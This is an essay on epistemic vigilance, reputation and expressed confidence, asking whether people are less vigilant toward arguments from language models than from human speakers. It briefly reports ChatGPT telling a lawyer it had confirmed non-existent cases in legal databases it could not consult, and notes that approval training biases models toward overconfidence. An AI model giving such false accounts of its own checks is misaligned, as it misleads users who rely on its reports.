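# Reputation, accountability and human vigilance toward arguments made by machines

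## How people decide whom and what to believe

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people assess whether to believe what others tell them. The term comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which sought to explain how people can rely so heavily on one another's word without constantly falling for falsehoods. People judge both the claim and its source, including how much the source knows, what they want, how reliable they have been, and what they stand to lose if caught misleading someone. Conversational AI systems now give advice, explanations and arguments to millions of people, but they have no careers or friendships to lose. Some researchers therefore suspect that human vigilance works less well on arguments from machines than on those from human persuaders. The main reply is that an argument, unlike a bare assertion, comes with reasons,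 so people can judge it without trusting its source.

### Vigilance between people

"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber and colleagues, 2010) starts from a conflict of interest between speakers and hearers. Hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to have some effect on the hearer and do best with whatever message achieves it, true or false. These interests sometimes coincide, as when parents teach their own children, but across the whole range of human conversation they often diverge. If competence were the only worry, hearers could almost trust blindly, since other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't. But if hearers took no precautions, speakers would mislead them whenever it was to the speakers' advantage, and at some point listening would stop being worth the effort. Since people do go on listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that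 they adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. They support this inference with a survey of other people's experiments and admit that several of their assumptions are rather speculative.

People can be vigilant without being suspicious by nature. The paper compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Any passer-by could knock into you, by accident or on purpose, yet people walk through crowds without worrying because everyone monitors everyone else's path, mostly without noticing, and watches more closely when somebody looks distracted or aggressive. On this view, trust in conversation also depends on mutual monitoring. Vigilance is the opposite of *blind* trust, and without vigilance ordinary trust would be too risky.

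On a rival view, people believe first and examine later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true, as one would expect if acceptance is automatic and rejection takes extra work. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. They could infer nothing from learning that it isn't, and if they had to guess, they might as well guess "true". When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with sentences that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

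In place of the believe-first picture, the 2010 paper has two processes running side by side. The hearer interprets an utterance as if she were going to accept it, while also checking whether she should. She ends up accepting it unless the check turns up a reason for doubt. (That "unless" is going to do a lot of work in the argument about machines.)

In source vigilance, one of two checks people make on what they are told, they assess the speaker's competence and benevolence, meaning whether she has genuine information and whether she intends to share it with this particular audience. Both depend on the topic and the occasion. You might trust Joan on Japanese prints in general but trust her less on the one she is trying to sell you. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which form quickly. Willis and Todorov (2006) found that judgments of trustworthiness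 made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit.

People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's demeanour, even with training, and even when the liars are three years old. Knowing a speaker's motives and record seems to help more. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before, and they take into account what others have told them about an informant's character. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will provide false information. Adults can also rely on reputation, which is what hearers remember and tell one another about a speaker's past reliability. People who deal repeatedly with the same partners have reason to protect their reputations. Reputation is most informative in small groups, where many people know the speaker at first hand. Sperber and colleagues are pessimistic about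 reputation on a larger scale, because hearers often accept one they cannot check only because everyone else has accepted it.

Content vigilance is the part that assesses the message, by its fit with what the hearer already believes and by the strength of its reasons. Some messages are believable from anyone, such as a logical proof, and some from no one, such as the spoken sentence "I am mute". Most fall in between, and there the hearer compares the message with background beliefs. She cannot search everything she knows, so she uses the small set of beliefs that understanding the sentence has already brought to mind. If the new claim clashes with these, what happens next depends on the source:

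- A drunk in the street tells you there is a white elephant around the corner. You dismiss it.
- You took Gil to be in his early twenties, and he tells you he is 29. You correct yourself, since he should know.
- You took Gil to be in his early twenties, and Lucy, whom you trust, says he must be in his early thirties. Now either your estimate or your faith in Lucy has to give way, and it isn't obvious which.

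Vigilance toward the speaker and vigilance toward the content affect each other. Hearers may accept an implausible claim from someone they trust enough, or lose trust in a speaker whose claim is too implausible. Checking a claim against what hearers already believe will not catch a falsehood that agrees with those beliefs. A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument instead of just asking for trust, so that hearers can see for themselves that the conclusion follows.

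### Language models and approval training

The language models discussed here are AI systems that converse and argue by producing text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on enormous collections of text and other data, so that its parameters store a great deal of information about the world, and then tune its behaviour. The first stage alone produces a model that only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then rambled through governors, executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. A tuned model answered in two sentences. Approval training is the part of tuning that makes a model give more of the answers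 that human judges, or models imitating them, rate highly. In the standard recipe, engineers start with a model that has already learned from examples how to answer questions. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The engineers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score any answer. Finally, they have the language model generate many answers and adjust it so that high-scoring ones become more likely.

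The preferred answer may be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternatives shown, and those may all be wrong. But approval training is now one component among several. Developers also train models on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and AI systems do some of the judging that people used to do. Approval training still shapes much of how a current model speaks, but much of its ability to get things right comes from other training.

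### The argument about machines

The case that vigilance is weaker against machine argument has four premises.

1. Human speakers stay mostly honest because exposure as a misleading speaker would cost them something.
2. Hearers rely on cues to that cost, a cue being any observable feature that a hearer uses to estimate reliability.
3. A language model does not bear the cost, and its cues do not carry the information that the same cues carry in a person.
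4. The checks that remain open to hearers do not make up the loss.

Therefore human vigilance is weaker against arguments made by machines than against arguments made by people.

The central idea of Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, is the "honest non-signal", a feature that a language model really has but that does not indicate what it would in a human. A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, because doing so is hard otherwise, but a language model's false statements are as polished as its true ones. A person who patiently attends to your problem gives up time that could go elsewhere, while the model gives up nothing. A doctor who tells you that your question is outside her specialty shows that she knows where her knowledge ends, and Maynard holds that language models have no native equivalent of this.

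Messages that take little effort to produce are not new, and people have learned to discount advertising. They can see that an advertisement's claims are easy to make and that the seller wants their money. In Maynard's account, a language model's text looks as though it took effort, responds to the reader's particular situation, and comes with no apparent self-interest. In the 2010 framework, hearers accept a claim unless they find a reason to doubt it. If vigilance consists in looking for such reasons, hearers will by default accept claims from a source that shows none of the features that normally raise doubt.

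The effort of producing a signal, such as the years of study behind a fluent lecture, is different from the penalty that deters deception, which falls only on speakers who mislead and are found out. A practised liar may talk fluently with no effort and still lose his job when the truth emerges. Maynard writes mostly about effort, with some remarks on stakes, whereas premise 1 is about the penalty. A finding that fluency now takes little effort would support premise 3 as far as fluency goes, but it would not show whether anyone is penalized when a model misleads.

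For premise 4 the most detailed case is by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*. He goes through five ways in which people decide whether to believe something they have read online, and asks how each fares with a chatbot:

- *Authority.* A chatbot, for Magnus, has a model of how people talk and no independent model of what they are talking about, so it isn't the sort of thing that could be an authority.
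- *Style.* Writing like a physicist used to be some evidence of knowing physics. A chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.
- *Plausibility.* This works in one direction only. ChatGPT once attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to James, Popper and Lewis, which anyone can see is wrong from the name. A plausible mistake would have got past.
- *Calibration.* You test a source on what you know, then trust it a little way beyond. With a human expert it would be an odd coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. ChatGPT could answer well on a neighbouring topic and then go badly wrong on the thesis itself.
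- *Sampling.* Asking several chatbots adds little, and if you are going to consult traditional sources as well, it is unclear what the chatbot is for.

His examples of chatbots going wrong involve the ChatGPT of late 2022 and 2023. In one, ChatGPT told a lawyer that it had confirmed some non-existent cases in legal databases, which it had no way to consult, whereas current systems can browse the web. He concludes only that chatbots frustrate many of the ordinary methods, and he allows that there may be others. Nearly all his cases are bare factual claims, with no step-by-step reasoning for the reader to follow.

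People normally guard against overconfident speakers by being vigilant. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express uncertainty in words, argues that vigilance is much less effective with a language model because its inner workings are opaque. The paper adds that training models for approval biases their answers towards confidence, and that a friendly, unconfrontational tone may itself lower vigilance.

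Maynard calls his framework hypothesis-generating and says that nobody has tested it directly. He expects the effect to shrink when users have been warned, know the subject well, or are comparing the model's output with other sources. Much human scepticism is learned, as it was with advertising over the twentieth century, so people may learn to resist this effect too.

Premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion still false if hearers can do without the cues they have lost. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on premise 4, and on whether argument in particular needs a trusted speaker. The conclusion also compares machines with human speakers, so a cue's absence in machines matters little if people read that cue badly in one another, as they do the demeanour of liars.

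### Two meanings of "weaker"

"Weaker vigilance" could mean that people get worse at telling true claims from false ones (lower discrimination) or that they come to believe more claims, true and false alike (a lower acceptance threshold). Counting correct answers does not show which has happened. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* points out that a person who believes everything can get the same score on a test of true and false statements as a person who believes nothing.

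Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which began as a way of studying how well observers pick out a signal from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to judgments of news. The measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

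The z here converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is the position, in standard deviations from the middle, of the point that has that share of the area to its left. A share of one half gives a z of 0, 84% gives about +1, and 16% gives about −1. The measure of the threshold, called c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. A lower c means the hearer believes things more readily.

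Here are three cases with invented figures. The first is how a group of people respond to human speakers, and the other two are ways they might respond to a machine.

| Case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Machine, possibility A | 90% | 70% | 1.28 − 0.52 ≈ 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Machine, possibility B | 90% | 57% | 1.28 − 0.18 ≈ 1.1 | −0.7 |

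In possibility A people are worse at telling true from false, and they also believe more. In possibility B they tell true from false exactly as well as before and simply trust more. Plain subtraction would miss this, because the gap between the two shares shrinks from 40 points to 33 and it looks as though something has been lost. On the bell-curve model nothing has, except caution: the same ability with a lower bar for belief produces just these figures. (The model assumes that true and false claims vary equally in how believable they seem. There are versions without that assumption.)

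Whether a lower threshold does harm depends on how many of the claims people hear are true. If 90 out of every 100 are true, the people in the first row judge 78 correctly, accepting 72 true claims and rejecting 6 false ones, while those in possibility B judge about 85 correctly. If only half are true, the people in the first row do better, with 70 correct against 66 or 67. The two groups do equally well when about 63 claims in 100 are true, if both kinds of mistake count equally. Extra trust in a source that is usually right can therefore leave people better informed, but a loss of discrimination cannot.

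Real data show that people can discriminate well between true and false claims and still have a high threshold for belief. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which a total of 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as far more accurate than false news, a gap of 1.12 standard deviations. (This gap was calculated from average ratings, so it is related to d′ but not comparable with the table.) They also leaned towards disbelief, and were somewhat better at rating false news as false than true news as true. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, the tendency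 to accept whatever agrees with one's own views. For any given claim, this tendency can look like an effect of either discrimination or threshold.

Machines could weaken people's vigilance in two ways. If fluency and assurance used to accompany better claims but now accompany all claims alike, people have less to help them tell good claims from bad, and their discrimination should fall. If nothing in a model's text prompts doubt, people should accept more of it, both true and false, and their threshold for acceptance should fall. To find out which of these happens, an experimenter has to present true and false claims from both people and machines. Counting how many people come to believe one falsehood, or measuring how far their opinions move, cannot distinguish the two effects.

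## Why most human speakers are honest when lying is cheap

The argument about machines starts from the premise that people are mostly honest because they would suffer if they were caught misleading others. Both sides of the main debate over this premise accept that most people tell the truth most of the time, but they disagree about why. The reason matters because it determines what to expect from a speaker who would not be harmed by exposure.

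### Two kinds of cost

Biologists face the same puzzle in animals. An unhealthy peacock would also attract mates by looking healthy, so why should a peahen trust his tail? The best-known answer is the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle. A large tail burdens a sickly bird more than a healthy one, so only healthy birds can grow an impressive tail. Honest peacocks still carry this burden, which is why the tail is a believable sign of health.

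Speech can't work like this, because a false sentence is no harder to say than a true one. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, allows a few exceptions, such as complicated forms of speech that only an able speaker can manage, which would include the fluent expert's speech in Maynard's argument. But most of what people say takes almost no effort. If anything keeps it honest, it has to be a deterrent, meaning a penalty that falls only on speakers caught misleading people.

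The anthropologist Olivier Morin compares the two kinds of cost in *No communication without reputation, no reputation without communication*, a 2015 book-club post from the International Cognition and Culture Institute (ICCI). A springbok that sees a lion may jump up and down, and one of several rival interpretations is that it is advertising how fast it can run. Jumping takes little effort, but a slow springbok that jumps suffers for it later, when the lion gives chase. The display therefore proves something only if there is a lion, the lion is fast and hungry, and the springbok knows this and has judged its own speed correctly. A peacock's tail, by contrast, indicates health wherever the bird is. Morin draws the same contrast between a nuclear test, which is itself expensive, and a declaration at the United Nations, which costs nothing to make but may bring trouble later if it is false.

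What a speaker's word is worth therefore depends on the circumstances around the speaker. Thom Scott-Phillips, whose book *Speaking Our Minds* is about how human communication evolved, named two conditions in a 2008 paper. Hearers must be able to check claims fairly easily, and speakers must pay when a claim turns out to be unreliable. In practice these conditions require several things:

- a lasting identity, since a speaker who can change names after every lie leaves the penalty behind
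- hearers who remember (people's memory for who told them something is generally poor, as Michaelian points out, so a hearer may discover a falsehood and no longer know whom to blame)
- a way to check, even if the evidence turns up long after the conversation
- future dealings, because the usual penalty is a refusal to deal with the speaker again, and this hurts only someone who wanted to
- gossip, which can turn the loss of one hearer's trust into the loss of many people's

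### When a lie pays

Consider first a single conversation between two people who will never meet again. Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, set out who gains and who loses:

| | Hearer trusts | Hearer distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is truthful | both gain | speaker has wasted the effort, hearer gains nothing |
| Speaker is untruthful | speaker gains, hearer loses | speaker has wasted the effort, hearer gains nothing |

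The speaker's result depends only on whether the hearer believes her, not on whether she tells the truth. No pair of fixed habits is stable, because always trusting her encourages her to deceive him, while never trusting her means he gives up everything he could have learned.

Repeated dealings change the calculation, as a simple model shows. A lie brings the speaker a one-time gain, g. With probability p the hearer finds out and never deals with her again. Each future dealing would have been worth v to her. She gives the next one a weight of δ, the one after that δ², and so on, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that covers both her impatience and the chance that they won't meet again. The dealings she stands to lose add up to δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which comes to δv/(1−δ). Misleading the hearer therefore pays unless

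g < p·δ·v/(1−δ)

Suppose a lie gains the speaker g = 10, each future dealing is worth v = 2, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. A speaker who is caught loses future dealings worth 18 in total. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, the expected loss is 9 and the speaker gains by lying. At 0.6 the expected loss is 10.8 and lying leaves the speaker worse off. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of discovery is about 0.56. In a one-off meeting there are no future dealings to lose, so any lie that brings a gain is worth telling. The model is only an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has measured g or v for ordinary conversation.

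In the model, the deterrent to lying depends on how much the speaker cares about the future. With δ at 0.8, the lost dealings are worth only 8, so even certain discovery wouldn't deter a lie that brings 10. Sperber and colleagues note that people differ in how heavily they discount the future, so some may adopt a policy of systematic trustworthiness that would not suit others. A general impression that someone is trustworthy may then have some basis. Gossip strengthens the deterrent. If word of the lie reaches one more partner whose dealings are worth as much, the expected loss at p = 0.5 rises from 9 to 18.

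Sperber doubted that repeated dealings are enough to keep people honest. The idea he was answering goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that God had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe one another. In the modern version, people who deal with each other repeatedly learn to be truthful, much as players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate. Sperber replied that some lies are more credible than some truths, and that powerful people care as much about an informant's loyalty as about her credibility, so she often gains by flattering them. He also argued that hearers rarely cut a liar off. People go on believing spouses, colleagues and politicians whom they know to have lied to them, and they are often right to, because someone who lied when it suited her may have every reason to tell the truth tomorrow.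 They also can't replace her as easily as a shopper can replace a dishonest shop, because each person knows things that nobody else can tell them. If a speaker who is caught loses only half of her future dealings, her expected loss at p = 0.6 falls from 10.8 to 5.4, and she again gains by lying.

p also varies, because checking takes effort that would be wasted if every speaker were honest. Hearers would then stop checking, and lying would become worthwhile again. So we should expect some lying to survive in any system that relies on deterrents. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* reports a simulation consistent with this. The simulated agents, loosely modelled on paper wasps, could signal a higher or lower rank than they had, and the simulation left out memory and reputation to isolate the effect of punishment. Eliminating deception took extremely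 harsh punishment and a long time. Under moderate punishment, some deceivers survived, provided they did not become too common.

### Do hearers keep speakers honest?

According to the 2010 account, most communication is honest partly because vigilant hearers leave speakers few occasions when a lie would be worth telling. Michaelian objected in 2013 that hearers are far too bad at catching lies for this to be the main explanation. He attributed the honesty mostly to the speakers themselves.

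He relies on several decades of lie-detection research, in which people typically watch recordings of strangers and judge who is lying. A survey of this work by the psychologist Aldert Vrij put average accuracy at 54.25%, compared with 50% for guessing at random. This is a d′ of about 0.2 if people lean neither towards belief nor towards disbelief. One problem is that liars behave much like truth-tellers. In a study covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars avert their gaze. Vrij found 46 studies that had tested this. Liars looked away more than truth-tellers in 5 of them and less in 6, and the other 35 found no difference. Training and professional experience, including police work, improve accuracy little. Studies of people in close relationships suggest that knowing the speaker well does not help either.

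People also tend to believe what they are told, which does little harm when few statements are lies. In experiments, they judge honesty more accurately when a larger share of the statements are honest.

Michaelian adopts the communication researcher Timothy Levine's explanation of why people detect lies with better than 50% accuracy. Levine compares lie detection to a true-or-false test of 100 questions on which nearly every student scores about 55. Because the scores vary so little, probably ten of the questions were so easy that everyone got them right and the other ninety so hard that everyone guessed. If each student had instead learned a tenth of the material and guessed the rest, scores would likely vary more. Likewise, Levine thinks a few people lie so badly that almost anyone can tell, and the rest lie undetectably. Hearers could then achieve 54% without constant monitoring, as long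 as they notice when somebody is behaving very oddly and start paying attention.

Michaelian infers that lies must be rare, because hearers who miss most of them would otherwise have stopped listening long ago. The few attempts to measure everyday lying suggest the same, though he admits that they are too limited to settle the matter. He argues that three things deter people from lying. The first is that others may find out later, from physical evidence or a third party, and stop dealing with the liar. The second is the guilt she feels about breaking a norm she has absorbed. The third is the mental effort of inventing a coherent story, holding back the truth when it comes to mind, and watching both her own behaviour and her hearer's. When Vrij's research group gave liars a heavier mental load, their lies became easier to spot. Unlike the first deterrent, the guilt and the effort affect a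 liar even if nobody ever finds out.

The internal drawbacks of lying help explain honesty in cases that the repeated-dealing model handles badly. A tourist given wrong driving directions is unlikely to come back and complain, and even less likely to know anyone whose opinion matters to you, so the penalty in the model is close to zero. The gain from misleading the tourist is also close to zero. *Someone told me*, a paper on how speakers protect their reputations, nevertheless counts giving tourists directions among the kinds of help that concern for reputation explains. Honesty may simply be less trouble here, since true information is generally easier to manage than false information that would serve equally well.

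Sperber answered in the same year with *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), which argues that speakers' honesty is to a large extent an effect of hearers' vigilance. He had reasoned in a 2001 paper that if hearers trusted systematically, speakers would notice, lose their fear of detection, and deceive more. So a low rate of lying doesn't show that vigilance makes little difference, just as a low rate of burglary in a street of locked houses doesn't show that the locks are useless. Sperber and colleagues had already conceded that people are bad at judging honesty from demeanour, and had asked for research on how hearers adjust their trust to the situation, the speaker and the topic. Hearers have little basis for such adjustments when they judge a recording of a stranger.

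Michaelian answers that the lie-detection results show hearers failing to make just these adjustments. He is also unimpressed by the experiments in which young children prefer reliable informants, because the experimenters tell the children which puppet is the liar or let them watch one puppet give wrong answers. These experiments test whether children avoid a known liar but not whether they can recognize an unknown one.

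Part of this disagreement is about what "vigilance" means. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies later and punish the liar, but he reserves the word for catching deception as it happens. If it also covers remembering who misled you and warning others, then the social penalties in his account are what Sperber has in mind. The p in the model is the chance that the lie is *eventually* discovered, and 54% accuracy at detecting lies as they are told is a poor guide to p.

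The two sides do differ over the inner costs, and over whether speakers would stay honest if hearers stopped caring. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, offer a hypothesis that connects the positions. They start from experiments in which people cheat when there is a clear incentive to, but only by small margins. People behave this way, they suggest, because they want to see themselves as someone others would choose to work with. Among the Martu, an Aboriginal Australian people, the hunters whom others picked most often as partners were the generous ones and not the most skilled. Where partners look for good motives behind good behaviour, the surest way to appear honest is to be honest. A schemer who works out the odds each time will sooner or later think nobody is watching when somebody is. So a person may be honest with no one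 checking, because she has inherited a disposition that vigilant partners rewarded in her ancestors. (By honesty Heintz and colleagues mean keeping to moral rules at some cost to oneself, which includes not lying but is broader.)

What should hearers expect, then, of a speaker who faces no penalty? If Sperber is right, she will be truthful as long as her interests agree with theirs, and hearers who know her position should trust her less and look harder at her reasons. If Michaelian is right, a human being in that position will still mostly tell the truth, since she still feels guilt and still finds lying an effort. His view is the more comforting one about people. But it is the more worrying one about any speaker who lacks the inner costs too, because his hearers accept by default, spot few lies, and have been relying all along on a restraint that was never theirs. (Whether a language model,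 or the company behind it, bears any comparable cost is a separate matter.)

### Does reputation depend on itself?

Morin agrees with Scott-Phillips that only deterrents could keep speech honest, but argues that explaining honesty by reputation is nearly circular. Scott-Phillips holds that liars lose their reputations, that people learn about reputations through gossip, and that gossip stays reliable because gossipers have reputations to lose too. Morin objects that gossip is itself communication, so it can be as deceptive as any other kind, and perhaps more so, since a reputation is often diffuse and can't be traced to anyone in particular.

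Morin adds that exposing a liar would have been hard before there was gossip. Suppose I tell you that a distant tree is full of apples, and when you get there it seems to be a manchineel, whose fruit is poisonous. To call me a liar, you need to know that I meant harm and wasn't just mistaken, and you need to be sure that you can tell a manchineel from an apple tree. Nobody else saw any of this, so only you would know to avoid me. Morin also asks how people came to have regular, mutually beneficial dealings with non-relatives, since without them there would be no cooperation to withdraw from a liar.

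Hugo Mercier, one of the authors of the 2010 paper, replied in the comments. You don't have to establish that I was malicious, he wrote. You trust me less because my information was bad, and this already gives me a reason to be more careful. Morin agreed that telling liars from the merely mistaken was not the worst of his problems, but he thought the solution imperfect. Penalties can discourage lying, but no incentive will make an ignorant person knowledgeable, and if you shun her for a mistake you lose whatever she may know next time. Mercier then argued that much of what hearers have to guard against is neither deceit nor incompetence but negligence. The informant heard somewhere that it was an apple tree, had no plans to go there herself, and passed the story on without mentioning that she wasn't sure. Punishing her won't improve her botany, but it will teach her to take more care over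 what she asserts. (She could have protected herself by sounding doubtful, since a confident assertion works partly as a promise.)

Negligence matters for the first premise because penalties can deter it too. A hearer who penalizes any unreliable statement doesn't need to know whether the speaker meant to deceive, and the threat of a penalty gives speakers a reason to check their facts as well as a reason not to lie.

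In his own reply, Scott-Phillips still thought that reputation keeps the overwhelming majority of human communication stable, but he said that Morin's questions were good and that he had no good answers yet. He suggested building a model to find the conditions under which such a system could emerge.

In one simulation, cooperation based on reputation rarely survived once players could lie about one another. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) adapts an existing model in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help others, and third parties who know a helpful player's good reputation help her in return. Between rounds, players ask each other about people they haven't dealt with. In the original model, these reports could be mistaken but never dishonest, and enough gossip corrected the mistakes.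 The new version let players lie about others' reputations, starting from a population in which 80% reported honestly. It tested four rules for deciding who deserves a good reputation, with 1,700 runs for each. Cooperation survived in 96 runs under the most favourable rule and in none under the least favourable. Starting with 90% honest reporters made little difference.

Cooperation collapsed because the model neither rewarded honest reports nor punished false ones. Számadó and colleagues conclude that reputation can sustain cooperation only if some further mechanism keeps the reports honest. The simulation illustrates Morin's gap, but it doesn't refute Scott-Phillips, because it leaves out the penalty he supposes, which is that dishonest gossips lose their own good reputations.

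Part of Morin's objection concerns only how the system began. It seems the system could have begun without gossip, since vervet and rhesus monkeys ignore alarm calls from an individual that has repeatedly given false ones. Sperber and colleagues, who mention this evidence, caution that the monkeys may simply be treating the caller as noise. The first premise is about adults today, who already have gossip, written records and courts. Morin's objection still applies to them because a reputation may be false.

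### Vigilance aimed at status

In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, the philosopher Joseph Shieber argues that people are vigilant, but that their vigilance isn't epistemic, because it doesn't reliably track honesty or competence. He notes that people are poor at detecting lies, and that customs officials and police officers also do poorly. He also cites a 2009 study by Antonakis and Dalgas, in which adults and even children who rated politicians' competence from photographs predicted election results with over 70% accuracy. Since nobody can read intelligence from a face, Shieber takes this as evidence that voters respond to something other than ability. He also uses against Sperber and colleagues their own remark that people often accept a reputation only because others accept it.

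If vigilance takes effort and doesn't track the truth, it must serve another purpose. Shieber proposes that people mainly monitor social status, their own and other people's, which he calls Machiavellian vigilance. Monkeys will give something up to look at pictures of higher-ranking monkeys, and this kind of vigilance is older than language. He argues that conversation also fits the proposal. If people talked to get information, they would want to listen more than speak and would keep track of who owed them news. Instead, they are usually impatient for their turn to speak and don't keep track of such debts.

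The evidence about faces and demeanour is strong, but it concerns cues that Sperber and colleagues had already mostly given up on. It doesn't show that people misuse a track record they have seen for themselves, and even small children use one sensibly. Jean-Louis Dessalles, a cognitive scientist, has another explanation for the eagerness to talk. He thinks people gain status by being good informants, in which case competing for status would reward accuracy. Shieber discusses this explanation and finds it too narrow.

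Shieber's doubts about reputation weaken the first premise more. If honest speakers in the repeated-dealing model also lose their reputations with a probability of 0.1, through rumour or bad luck, each expects to lose 1.8. At p = 0.6 a liar still expects to lose 10.8, but that is only 9 more than an honest speaker does, so a lie that gains 10 is worth telling. A penalty deters less when it also falls on honest people, even if liars lose as much as before.

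Shieber replies to Dessalles that what earns status varies from group to group. At a scientific conference, a speaker may gain status by having accurate and surprising information. In a group that cares more about loyalty, she may lose no status by misleading people, even if everyone remembers what she told them.

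## Expressed confidence as a promise

The threat of a penalty can reassure a hearer only if she can tell that the speaker faces one. The second premise of the argument about machines is that hearers judge this from cues. The cue psychologists have studied most closely is how confident the speaker sounds.

### Assertion as a commitment

Around 1900 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed that to assert something is to take responsibility for its truth. An actor on stage says sentences without asserting them. Peirce's clearest case of assertion was the affidavit, a sworn statement that can get the signer into trouble if it is false. On his view everyday assertion is a milder version of the same act. If a neighbour tells you flatly that the shop is open and you find it shut, you can hold it against her.

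She could have committed herself less by saying "I suppose the shop is open". When people rank expressions of certainty, they put "positive" and "certain" near the top and "think" and "suppose" near the bottom. Likewise, "the shop must be open" is a stronger claim than "it might be".

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, used this idea to explain why confident speakers are persuasive. A committed speaker accepts in advance that she will lose something if her message proves unreliable. Speakers with weak evidence would be unwise to take that risk, so hearers have a reason to believe speakers who take it. The loss has to be real to deter false confidence, because "I'm sure" is as easy to say as "I think". If people could sound certain at no risk, everyone would always do so, and hearers would stop paying attention to expressed confidence.

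The theory makes three predictions:

1. Confident messages persuade more people than hesitant ones. (Earlier research had already established this.)
2. A speaker whom people believed because she sounded confident pays for it when the message proves unreliable.
3. She pays more than a speaker whom people believed for some other reason, such as competence.

In the experiments on the second prediction, participants received the same advice from a confident person and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. After learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident person more. To test the third prediction, Vullioud and colleagues had participants choose either between advisers who differed in confidence or between advisers who differed in competence. Participants tended to follow the more confident or more competent adviser, and when the advice turned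 out to be wrong, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one.

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, repeated the basic comparison with an office story. Participants imagined being a supervisor who has a presentation to give and can't find the projector. Peter is sure that Louis took it to the central office. Adam thinks so too, but says he isn't certain. Both were wrong, as the projector had only been misplaced. Participants then chose which of the two to give a demeaning project, and which to ask to recommend a kindergarten for their children. Of 37 participants, 27 (73%) gave the project to Peter and 31 (84%) asked Adam about kindergartens. Participants had to pick somebody, so these figures show which way people lean but not how strongly.

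The loss of trust alone doesn't prove that people were punishing Peter. His mistake shows that his confidence is a poor guide to whether he is right, whereas Adam seems to know when he might be wrong, so a hearer who only wanted good information would also prefer Adam. The demeaning project is better evidence of a penalty, because giving it to Peter doesn't get the supervisor any better information.

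### Good reasons and lucky guesses

Hearers judge confident speakers on more than whether they were right. Truth would be the only test if speakers were responsible just for the truth of what they assert, as in Peirce's formula. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) reports two online experiments, with 108 and 109 participants, in which two witnesses to a car accident disagree about which car was at fault but identify the same man as a passenger. One witness is confident about everything, while the other hedges about the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose testimony to believe, first at the start, again after learning whether the man really was the passenger, and again after learning what the witnesses had been able to see.

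In the first experiment, both witnesses were wrong for an understandable reason, since the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the second, both were right only by luck, since camera footage showed that the passenger had his back to them the whole time.

| | At the start | After learning whether they were right | After learning about their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
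| **Wrong, with good evidence** | | | |
| Confident witness | 4.38 | 2.67 | 4.07 |
| Hedging witness | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Share believing the confident one | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| **Right, with weak evidence** | | | |
| Confident witness | 4.42 | 4.79 | 3.43 |
| Hedging witness | 4.03 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Share believing the confident one | 65% | 74% | 49% |

The story of the twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility. The lucky witness was rated lower than the one who had hedged, even though everything he said about the passenger was true. Participants seem to have expected a confident speaker to have good grounds. The philosopher Markus Kneer found something similar when he asked people directly what it is acceptable to assert. They accepted a false statement if the speaker had good reason to believe it, and rejected a true one if she didn't. The lucky witness neither lied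 nor made a mistake, but he spoke as if he had seen something he hadn't, so his lower rating supports Mercier's point that much of what hearers guard against is negligence.

Nobody penalized the hedging witness for being too cautious, and his rating barely moved when he proved right. Pozzi and Mazzarella explain that a speaker who makes no commitment cannot break one, so he is believed less but also risks less. This is a flaw for hearers, because a speaker can hedge about something she knows, lead people to ignore true information, and face no penalty.

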